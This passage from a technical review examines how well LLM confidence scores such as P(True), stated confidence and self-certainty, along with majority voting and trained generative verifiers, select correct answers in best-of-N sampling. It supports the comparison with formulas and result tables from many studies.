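P(True) was the best at ranking answers to the same question, but its 62.3% is closer to chance than to reliable selection. The written verdict was the best-calibrated score but the worst at this task, which can happen when a score hardly varies. Stated confidence had the best Brier score but ranked these answers worse than P(True) did.

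The published formula gives no credit for ties. Verdicts of 0 or 1 would tie too often to reach 52.2% under that formula, so the reported figures were probably calculated by giving ties half credit or leaving them out.

For Gemma-2-9B on MATH, the wider the gap between two answers' P(True) scores, the more often the higher-scoring answer was right. The scores also seem to reflect visible flaws in reasoning. Two PhD students read 90 solutions without seeing the scores or the correct answers. They noted signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the solutions with low confidence relative to others for the same question, compared with 33% of those with high relative confidence. Low-confidence solutions more often skipped calculations or gave final answers that weren't among the options, but they didn't clearly waver between options more often. The 90 solutions aren't a typical sample, because they came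 from cases where weighting votes by confidence changed whether the final answer was right.

These models predate the current generation of reasoning models. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied five newer ones, from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They measured certainty, which is how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few tokens while it writes an answer. This measure is related to text probability, and the model does not judge its finished answer.

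Certainty averaged over the whole answer separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. This held for all five models and all four measures of certainty. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at ranking answers to the same question, while the smaller Gemma model did comparatively well on both tasks. Information about difficulty appeared early in the text, and the weaker information about correctness was more concentrated near the end. For four of the five models, certainty on the tokens of the final answer was best for ranking answers to the same question.

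This is only indirect evidence about P(True). The judge computes P(True) after reading the complete answer, so that score might capture more of what matters. But the evidence suggests that training a model to reason won't by itself produce a score that is useful for choosing among its answers.

### Stronger and reasoning-trained judges

A judge's size or training does not reliably predict how well its P(True) works. Phalod tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Each model picked the option with the highest text probability, corrected for length, and then judged whether its pick was correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the text-probability score. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of its P(True) was only 0.667.

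DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a reasoning model, did worse. Its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.494 on TruthfulQA, no better than guessing, while its text-probability score reached 0.614. On ARC-Challenge, its P(True) also ranked answers worse than text probability with either of two prompts. But Phalod computed the verdict immediately after the prompt, so the model had no chance to reason before judging. The result shows that reasoning training doesn't guarantee a good instant verdict, but it is weak evidence about verdicts the model reaches after checking the answer.

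P(True) scores from small models could be misleading as well as uninformative. TinyLlama-1.1B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so wrong answers usually scored above right ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewording the request as an audit raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tested larger models on questions about tables. The table below shows AUROCs on the 836 TableBench questions. Agreement is the share of five sampled answers that match the most common one.

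| Model | P(True) | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.768 | 0.723 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.699 | 0.747 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.624 | 0.697 | 0.854 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.623 | 0.675 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.423 | 0.756 | 0.814 |

Gemini's P(True) was worse than guessing, and agreement did best wherever Voss measured it. But agreement requires five answers per question, and its score applies to the most common one, which for Llama was right more often than the single answer scored with P(True). Voss describes P(True) as the model's "self-assessed probability" in a second turn, which could mean either a token probability or a stated number, so Voss's figures are weaker evidence about P(True) than Phalod's or Gulati and Wunder's.

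### Is it better to ask for a number?

In Voss's experiments, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than P(True) in six of eight comparisons, four on TableBench and two on another table benchmark, WikiTableQuestions. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that P(True) did better when they compared answers to the same question. These results could both hold if stated confidence mostly reflects how hard the question looks, which would help separate right answers from wrong ones across questions but not among answers to the same question. Stated confidence also had a better Brier score in Taubenfeld and colleagues' pooled results, which fits this explanation, but neither study tests it.

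Other comparisons are too small or indirect to be conclusive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.19 for token-based P(True), 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.31 for agreement among samples. With only 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 0.14, so the order could easily change with a different set of questions.

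How well P(True) works may depend on the type of model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in ordinary models, a log-probability score consistently separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, but in reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven tests. The suggested reason is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its written reasoning, so the probabilities at one answer token capture only part of it. P(True) could have the same weakness when the model writes out a long check before giving its verdict.

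Comparing an answer with alternative answers may improve P(True) more than changing how the model reports confidence. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, raw P(True) and stated confidence were about equally calibrated for Llama-3.2-3B, with calibration errors of 0.161 and 0.170 over 2,000 questions. The researchers then computed P(True) for alternative answers to each question and rescaled the scores to sum to 1, which cut the error to 0.065. They had chosen their four models because the rescaled score was better calibrated than stated confidence on them, so the advantage may not extend to other models.

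*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two confidence scores stated by recent commercial models. The model gave one with its answer and the other, which the paper calls P(True), when asked in a second request to judge that answer. On 99 TriviaQA questions, the first score had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, and P(True) had 0.920 and 0.959. Both scores separated right from wrong answers well, but DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight. Moving one DeepSeek error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11, so these data can't show which method is better.

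Rewording the second request changed the scores enough to move between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Automatic matching against the answer key initially marked 14 of DeepSeek's 100 answers wrong, but four of these were correct, and another was for a question that Meyer and colleagues dropped because its answer was disputed. As models make fewer real errors, mistakes in the answer key will make up a larger share of apparent errors, and a judge that rightly gives high scores to correct answers marked wrong will look overconfident.

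## Does picking the answer with the highest P(True) improve accuracy?

It can, but only up to a limit that depends on how often the judge approves wrong answers. Suppose the judge gives plain yes/no verdicts and a program picks at random among the answers that pass. For a given question, let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, t the chance that the judge passes a right answer, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. A share pt of all answers are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. As N grows, at least one answer is almost sure to pass, so accuracy tends to

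ceiling = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. Drawing a thousand answers instead of sixteen would not raise it, because wrong answers would still pass at the same rate.

The judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 4.5 here. Lowering f helps much more than raising t. Halving f to 0.1 raises the ceiling to 79%, while passing every right answer raises it only to 68%. The ceiling also depends heavily on the question. If only 5% of the generator's answers are right, the ceiling with the same judge is 19%.

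Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on short programming problems. They judged programs with each problem's standard unit tests, then used a much larger set of tests to determine which were actually correct. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

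They also gave one point for a right program and deducted points for a wrong one that passed. With such a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

### When the highest scores go to wrong answers

P(True) is a continuous score, so best-of-N has no fixed pass mark. The winning score rises as N grows, and accuracy comes to depend on the few answers with the very highest scores. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out the consequences using the ROC curve, which plots t against f as the pass mark moves from strict to lenient. If s is the slope of the curve at its strict end, accuracy for large N tends to

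limit = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

This is the earlier formula with t/f replaced by s, the ratio of the two pass rates when almost nothing passes.

A judge can be good overall and still have a bad slope at the high-score end. Suppose 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones score at least 0.8, as in the first example, but 10% of wrong answers score 0.99 and only 1% of right ones do. The other high scores are exactly 0.8, and all remaining answers score 0.2. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent for p = 0.3.

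| N | Yes/no verdict | Score with a bad top end | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 43 | 51 |
| 4 | 58 | 51 | 76 |
| 8 | 65 | 44 | 94 |
| 16 | 66 | 26 | 99.7 |

With the flawed score, accuracy peaks at N = 4 and eventually falls to 4%, even though the score's AUROC is 0.81, close to the verdict's 0.85. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy cannot fall as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, which means that higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be right as lower-scoring ones, even among the highest scores.

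AUROC does determine what happens at N = 2:

gain over a random pick = p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1)

Here AUROC is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. In the experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the right answer had the higher P(True) in 62.3% of such pairs. If each answer has probability p of being right, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers should raise accuracy by p(1 − p) × (2 × 0.623 − 1). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the gain should be at most 0.25 × 0.246, or about 6 percentage points.

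Results at small N are a poor guide to results at large N. Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer GSM8K questions and used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as judges, which reasoned before grading each answer. The two judges led to the same accuracy when there were few answers to choose from, but to different accuracies as the number grew.

Accuracy can also fall in practice. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) used trained scorers to decide which partial solutions a model should continue. With one scorer, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 MATH problems dropped from 43.2% to 23.0% as the number of candidates increased from 4 to 100, though accuracy improved with other scorers over the same range.

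### Scoring answers alone or side by side

Ren and colleagues ran an early test of P(True) as a selection rule. They used the TruthfulQA answers described earlier and sampled four summaries of each of 1,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The judge either assessed each candidate alone or saw all of them in a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of selected answers and summaries that were good.

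| Selection rule | TruthfulQA, PaLM 2 | TruthfulQA, GPT-3 | TL;DR, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 48.2 | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| Text probability, corrected for length | 52.8 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| p(Yes), each candidate alone | 59.1 | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| p(Yes), with the other candidates shown | 59.0 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| Multiple choice among all candidates | 58.3 | 72.2 | 70.2 |

Choosing between answers side by side was clearly better than p(Yes) for GPT-3 and about as good for PaLM 2. The chosen letter's probability is a weak score across questions, partly because several right answers can split the probability between them. Ren and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, picking an answer by multiple choice and then using p(Yes) to decide whether to release it. With PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, this separated right picks from wrong ones as well as p(Yes) alone did. On TL;DR, the combined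 method's AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing.

Ren and colleagues did not report how often a random pick would have been good, so we can't tell from these results how much judging helped. Picking by text probability is a poor substitute for a random pick, because it may favour bad answers. The differences on TL;DR are also small, and the model that labelled the summaries agreed with human raters only 71% of the time.

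Direct comparison helped more in a larger study of response quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. Picking the response with the highest judge score gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, and the judge gave 67% of pairs equal scores. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%. P(True) might also recover some of the missing improvement, since it rarely produces exact ties.

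Picking the best candidate gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) finds that judges are less accurate at picking a research agent's one sound run from among four to seven flawed ones than at telling it from a single flawed one. Some drop is inevitable, because the judge must rank the sound run above every flawed one. A judge that does this 80% of the time against each flawed run would pick the sound run over five flawed ones only 33% of the time if its errors were independent. Ordinary best-of-N is often easier than this test because several candidates may be right.

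### Majority vote

If answers end in a number or a letter, majority vote, also called self-consistency, is a simple alternative that needs no judge. It returns the most common final answer. This works because right answers match each other, while wrong ones tend to differ.

Voting can pick the right answer even when most sampled answers are wrong, as long as the right answer is the most common one. *Best-of-∞* tests GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. Over all 30 problems, a single answer was right 74% of the time and the most common answer was right 90% of the time. On one problem, only 17 of 85 answers were right, but no wrong answer was as common. On another, 14 of 85 were right and one wrong answer was more common. Sampling more answers to that problem would make the vote more likely to fail, but a good judge could still pick a right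 one.

Few studies directly compare majority vote with P(True) alone, but *Best-of-∞* (2025) compares voting with a related method. The model that wrote the answers read the last 5,000 characters of five solutions, reasoned about them and chose one, which takes far more computation than P(True). The table shows the percent accuracy of each selection rule when applied to the same answers. Perfect selection means choosing a right answer whenever one is among the five.

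| Model and test | Random pick | Judge | Majority vote | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.7 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH500 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | 64.0 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 85.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 86.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 92.7 |
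| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 |

The judge beat a random pick in every row, but majority vote beat the judge in six of the seven. Several of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. Still, the judge's extra reading and reasoning gave no clear advantage over counting answers. Neither method helped much on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question has only four options, so wrong answers can't spread out much, which probably makes majority vote less effective.

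*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports, by contrast, that a judge's first choice out of eight candidates was right more often than the majority vote on all five benchmarks. The gain was 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 5.9 on GPQA and as much as 10.6 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The gains came from questions on which right answers were present but less common. On those questions, the judge did better than the vote 54.5% of the time and worse 24.5% of the time. When more than 62.5% but not all of the candidates were right, using the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

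These results are compatible with the previous table if the proportion of right answers differs between the tests. Majority voting is hard to improve on when the right answer is already the most common, but it's useless when a wrong answer outnumbers it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. Even a large majority can agree on a wrong answer, so nobody choosing an answer knows which case applies to a given question.

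Voting is impossible when no two outputs are the same, as with programs, proofs and essays, but a score can still rank them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies judges to long agent tasks, such as tasks that involve code execution or robotics. Using a finer scoring scale, repeating the judgment and judging each criterion separately all improved best-of-N selection.

### Self-certainty and weighted votes

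A model's confidence while writing an answer is another possible score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the model's probabilities are from being spread evenly over the vocabulary:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The answer's score is the average over its positions.

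Self-certainty needs no judging pass, but it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which commercial services usually don't provide. P(True) also takes little extra compute when a model judges its own answer immediately after writing it, because the model can reuse the computation already done for the answer, while a separate judge would have to read the whole answer first. Taubenfeld and colleagues did this by adding about 20 tokens of instructions and generating one more token.

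Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty with Llama-3.1-8B on three mathematics sets and on CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of short programs. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column of results is the accuracy of a single draw, taken as the first answer that followed the required format.

| Test | N | First answer | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
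| GSM8K | 8 | 82.1 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 8 | 49.1 | 54.6 | 58.6 | 58.9 |
| MATH | 64 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 17.7 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| CRUXEval | 8 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| CRUXEval | 64 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

Picking the answer with the highest self-certainty was more accurate than a single draw but less accurate than majority vote in every test. It also gained less from extra answers. On MATH, going from 8 answers to 64 added 2.1 points with self-certainty and 4.8 with majority vote. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern on mid-level MATH problems. With 4 answers, self-certainty reached 83.3% and majority vote 83.6%. With 64, they reached 84.1% and 87.6%.

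For code generation, where voting doesn't work, choosing answers by self-certainty did better than generating a single answer from the most probable tokens, both for Llama-3.1-8B and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. In the five-answer comparison from *Best-of-∞*, however, self-certainty was much less useful. It scored slightly below a random pick on MATH500 (93.5% against 93.9%) and for Phi-4-reasoning on AIME 2025 (63.1% against 64.0%).

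Kang and colleagues also had Llama read all the answers and choose the one most consistent with the others. On CRUXEval, its choice was right 43.8% of the time with 8 answers and 41.3% with 64, which is worse than taking the first answer. Small models may be unable to compare dozens of solutions in one prompt.

The last column of the table shows a vote weighted by confidence. Suppose three of five answers are 12, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and two are 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. A plain vote returns 12. Adding up the scores gives 1.3 for 12 and 1.5 for 15, so a weighted vote returns 15. Kang and colleagues use ranks instead of raw scores, giving the answer ranked r out of N a weight of (N − r + 1)^p. The table uses p = 1.2, and the improvement over a plain vote is at most 0.7 points.

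Taubenfeld and colleagues weight votes by P(True). For answers with scores c₁ to c_N, the weight of answer i is

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

A very large T gives every answer the same weight, which is a plain majority vote. A T close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the answer with the highest P(True), which is best-of-N. They chose T for each model using a tenth of the data, so this method needs some labelled answers.

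Across nine models and four datasets, weighting votes by P(True) raised accuracy over a plain vote by a relative 1.6% with 5 answers and 1.1% with 10. That is about one percentage point if a plain vote is right 70% of the time. The saving in computation is larger, since a plain vote needed 18.6 answers on average to match 10 answers weighted by P(True). A plain vote needed only about 14.5 to match 10 answers weighted by length-corrected text probability or stated confidence. When raw P(True) replaced the exponential weights, the 18.6 fell to 14.8, because the raw scores are often so close together that they barely affect the vote.

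For questions with short final answers, P(True) is more useful for weighting a vote than for picking an answer without one. The ceiling formula helps explain this. A single wrong answer with an extreme score can make best-of-N fail, but a weighted vote usually fails only when several samples give the same wrong answer.

### Judging with the same model or another one

A model's own wrong answers are often ones it finds convincing, which raises f and lowers the ceiling. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared judges from the same model, the same family and other families, using 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks. The judges reasoned and then answered "correct" or "incorrect". For each pairing, Lu and colleagues calculated

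verifier gain = share of passed answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

For the example at the start of this section, that is 66% − 30%, or 36 points.

Judging improved accuracy least when models judged their own answers, slightly more when the answers came from their own family, and most when they came from other families. Judging their own answers barely improved accuracy for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason at length. These models may already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own.

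The smaller gain when a strong model judges its own answers may also be partly because most of those answers are already right, which leaves little room for improvement. When it judges answers from other model families, many come from weaker models that make more errors, and those errors may be easier to spot.

Verifier gain can also overstate how much selection improves accuracy, because it pools answers to different questions. In the earlier example, 90% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones are right. A judge that responds only to difficulty, passing nearly every answer to an easy question and almost none to a hard one, has a verifier gain of close to 35 points. But if the generator must retry each question until an answer passes, accuracy stays at 55%. Lu and colleagues found that, across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain correlated with the improvement from actual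 resampling, so it is useful for comparing judges but may not predict the size of the improvement.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds even less benefit from a single judge. One model rated each candidate from 0 to 10, and picking by these ratings achieved a near-zero or negative share of the possible improvement on every benchmark. Consensus among independently trained models beat the generator's own majority vote on all five benchmarks. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, it led by 6.6 points (two problems) with 4 candidates, 13.3 points (four problems) with 8, and 20.0 points (six problems) with 12. Consensus requires running several models, so a fair comparison would let the generator use that extra computation to produce more answers.

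Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on science and general-knowledge questions. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes much less work than filling it in, but checking a factual answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it.

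## What does training a model to give verdicts add?

A prompted judge gets no feedback on which of its verdicts are right. Training on labelled answers provides that feedback, which could improve best-of-N by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on such labels in 2021, but it gave its score through an extra numerical output. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to reply "Yes" or "No" through ordinary next-token prediction, and called it a generative verifier.

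### Learning from "Yes" and "No"

The training data come from questions with known answers. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues took about 7,200 questions, sampled 50 solutions to each from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and labelled each solution by its final answer. They kept at most 16 right and 16 wrong solutions per question. Each training example consists of a question, a solution, the line "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the correct reply. Fine-tuning then minimizes

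loss = −log p(Yes) for a right solution, and −log p(No) for a wrong one

In the first table, solution A is right and has a p(Yes) of 0.72, so its loss is 0.33. Solution C is wrong and has a p(No) of 0.30, so its loss is 1.20.

Since p(Yes) equals P(True) times the total probability on the two verdicts, the loss for a right solution splits into two terms:

−log p(Yes) = −log P(True) − log(p(Yes) + p(No))

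For A, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. The first term is the usual classifier loss, with the gap between the two logits as the classifier's output. The second term only trains the model to reply with one of the two words. So there is little reason to expect this plain version to differ much from an ordinary trained classifier.

Like the Brier score, this loss is a proper scoring rule. Over many answers that the verifier cannot distinguish, it is lowest when P(True) equals the share that are right. But this is the share in the training data, which Zhang and colleagues split evenly between right and wrong solutions. Suppose a generator is right 73% of the time, and the training set contains equal numbers of its right and wrong answers, drawn at random. Answers that score 0.5 will then be right 73% of the time in actual use. Like squaring the scores earlier, this affects which answers pass a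 fixed threshold but not which answer best-of-N picks.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the verifier to write correct solutions:

total loss = verdict loss + λ × loss on correct solutions

Adding the solutions to the training data improved verification on every task, though giving them too large a weight λ made it worse. For GSM8K, λ was 1/4. The score for a new solution is p(Yes), the probability the trained model assigns to "Yes".

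### Writing a check before the verdict

In a second version, the verifier writes a step-by-step check and then answers the same yes/no question. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the example checks for training. Its prompt included another solution that reached the right answer, which made mistakes easier to find. Zhang and colleagues kept only checks whose verdict matched the label. Without the extra solution, many of the checks they kept would have been poor, because a guess matches the label half the time.

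One check can go wrong, so they sampled K = 32 checks per solution and averaged:

score = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | question, solution, check i)

Suppose K, the number of checks per solution, is 4. A right solution gets 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.97, which average 0.75. A wrong one gets 0.99, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, which average 0.27. The wrong solution would score higher if only the first check were used. As with an untrained judge, each value is close to 0 or 1 once the check is written. The average is still an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.08 if K is 32 and three-quarters of checks favour the solution.

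### The results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models of 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters as verifiers for Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions. On GSM8K, Gemini solved 73% of problems with a single answer. Using the 9-billion-parameter verifier and its written checks to pick from 16 answers raised this to 93.4%. On the much harder MATH problems, the same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6% by picking from 32 answers per problem, and it also beat majority vote.

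The plain yes/no version did only as well as an ordinary trained classifier, or slightly better. Almost all of the advantage over a classifier therefore came from the written checks. But a classifier is already a strong baseline, as these accuracies on mathematics questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, show (in percent, again with verifiers trained on grade-school problems):

| Subject | Single answer | Classifier | Written checks |
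|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Written checks help most when a solution reads well but contains a specific mistake. In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution gave the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the average score over written checks was 0.0015. But a check can reach the right verdict and still contain errors. In another example, the check found the real mistake but also marked a correct step as wrong.

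Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, without training it as a verifier, to write 32 checks of each solution, and took the majority verdict. It did worse than all three trained Gemma verifiers, although it is a more capable model than any of them. This is good evidence that training matters, but the comparison puts Gemini at a slight disadvantage because it was judging its own solutions, and models tend to accept their own mistakes as correct.

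### What the labels supply

A cleaner comparison uses the same model with and without verdict training. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems. This training already labels each solution right or wrong, so they used the same labels to train a second version on the yes/no loss as well. Both versions scored their own solutions by p(Yes), without writing out a check first.

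With 512 answers per question, the version with verdict training was 4% more accurate on MATH problems and over 10% more accurate on graduate-level physics questions. Part of this gain came from better solutions, because verdict training also made the model more accurate when it gave only one answer. The scores improved too, with verdict accuracy on a balanced set rising from about 50% (chance) to about 80% as Sareen and colleagues gave the yes/no loss more weight.

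Giving verdicts more weight in training can make the model worse at solving problems. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with its group's average, the same increase in weight cut the model's solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With a related method, solving accuracy was highest at a moderate weight.

Training partly helps by teaching a model to complete a check. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, prompted reasoning models to judge each step of a solution. The models often solved the problem from scratch, repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or gave no usable verdict. Fine-tuning on 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched human labels mostly fixed this. The smallest model gained over 70 points on F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a judge handles both right and wrong solutions well. A 14-billion-parameter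 version also beat a classifier that Khalifa and colleagues had trained from the same base model on about 90 times as many step labels.

Training on labels can also teach a verifier the wrong skill. If all the sampled solutions to a question are right, the verifier can lower its loss by recognizing that the question is easy, which doesn't help it choose among answers. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) therefore removed questions whose solutions were all right or all wrong. When they left these questions in, their verifier learned less well, and the gap widened as training continued.

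Writing style is another shortcut for a verifier. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule on mathematical proofs that people had graded. The rule rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts the rest only if they contain a row of three hyphens. It judged 65% of the proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens. A verifier trained on such labels could learn the same cues.

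### Outside the training domain

Verifiers trained on mathematics often help in other subjects too. Khalifa and colleagues trained a verifier only on mathematical solutions, and it beat classifiers trained on the full set of step labels by 8% on graduate-level science questions and 4.5% on programming problems.

The evidence on proofs is less encouraging. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,000 graded proofs, rewarding verdicts that matched the grade. They tested it on 204 proofs from recent olympiads, which were harder and less often correct than the training proofs. They also tested it on solutions to 19 competition problems with numerical answers; half of the solutions were right. In the table, precision is the percentage of passed solutions that are right, and recall is the percentage of right solutions that pass.

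| Judge | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Numerical answers: precision | Numerical answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, untrained | 22.9 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Default prompt, trained | 54.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Stricter prompt, untrained | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |
| Stricter prompt, trained | 49.7 | 95.8 | 66.3 | 22.7 |

With the default prompt, training greatly improved precision on proofs but barely improved it on the numerical problems, even though the trained judge passed far fewer solutions there. The ratio t/f in the earlier ceiling formula rose about fourfold on proofs but only from 1.5 to 1.7 on numerical answers. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model learned to detect faults of presentation, such as missing justifications, more than mathematical errors. The third row supports this explanation, since a stricter prompt had much the same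 effect as training.

Shi and Jin got a better result on proofs, but tested only ten. Their verifier, trained only on problems with definite answers, accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones.

### Verifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on example checks limits a verifier to imitating them. Reinforcement learning lets it write its own checks and rewards it for correct verdicts. Shi and Jin gave a reward of 1 when the written verdict (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) matched the label and −1 when it did not. Their 32-billion-parameter verifier, Heimdall, wrote longer checks as training progressed. Its accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and to 97.5% with a majority vote over many checks. They had used AIME 2024 to choose the final version, so AIME 2025 is a fairer test, and accuracy on it levelled off at about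 96% with repeated checks.

This reward has a different effect on the score from the yes/no loss. Suppose answers of some kind are right 70% of the time, and the verifier writes "1" for them with probability π. Its expected reward is

0.7 × (2π − 1) + 0.3 × (1 − 2π) = 0.4 × (2π − 1)

which is highest at π = 1. The yes/no loss is lowest when the probability is 0.7. A reward for matching verdicts therefore favours certainty, even where the evidence is mixed.

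Shi and Jin didn't use the verdict's token probability at all. They got a graded score by running several checks and averaging the verdicts. For problems with a final answer, they scored each distinct answer separately. They averaged the verdicts on the solutions that reach it, and subtracted a penalty that is larger when fewer solutions do:

score of answer a = average verdict − α × ln(NM) / (nₐM + 1)

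where N is the total number of solutions, M is the number of checks of each, and nₐ is the number of solutions that reach answer a. With α = 0.1, 16 solutions and one check each, the penalty is 0.14 for an answer that appears once and 0.03 for one that appears nine times.

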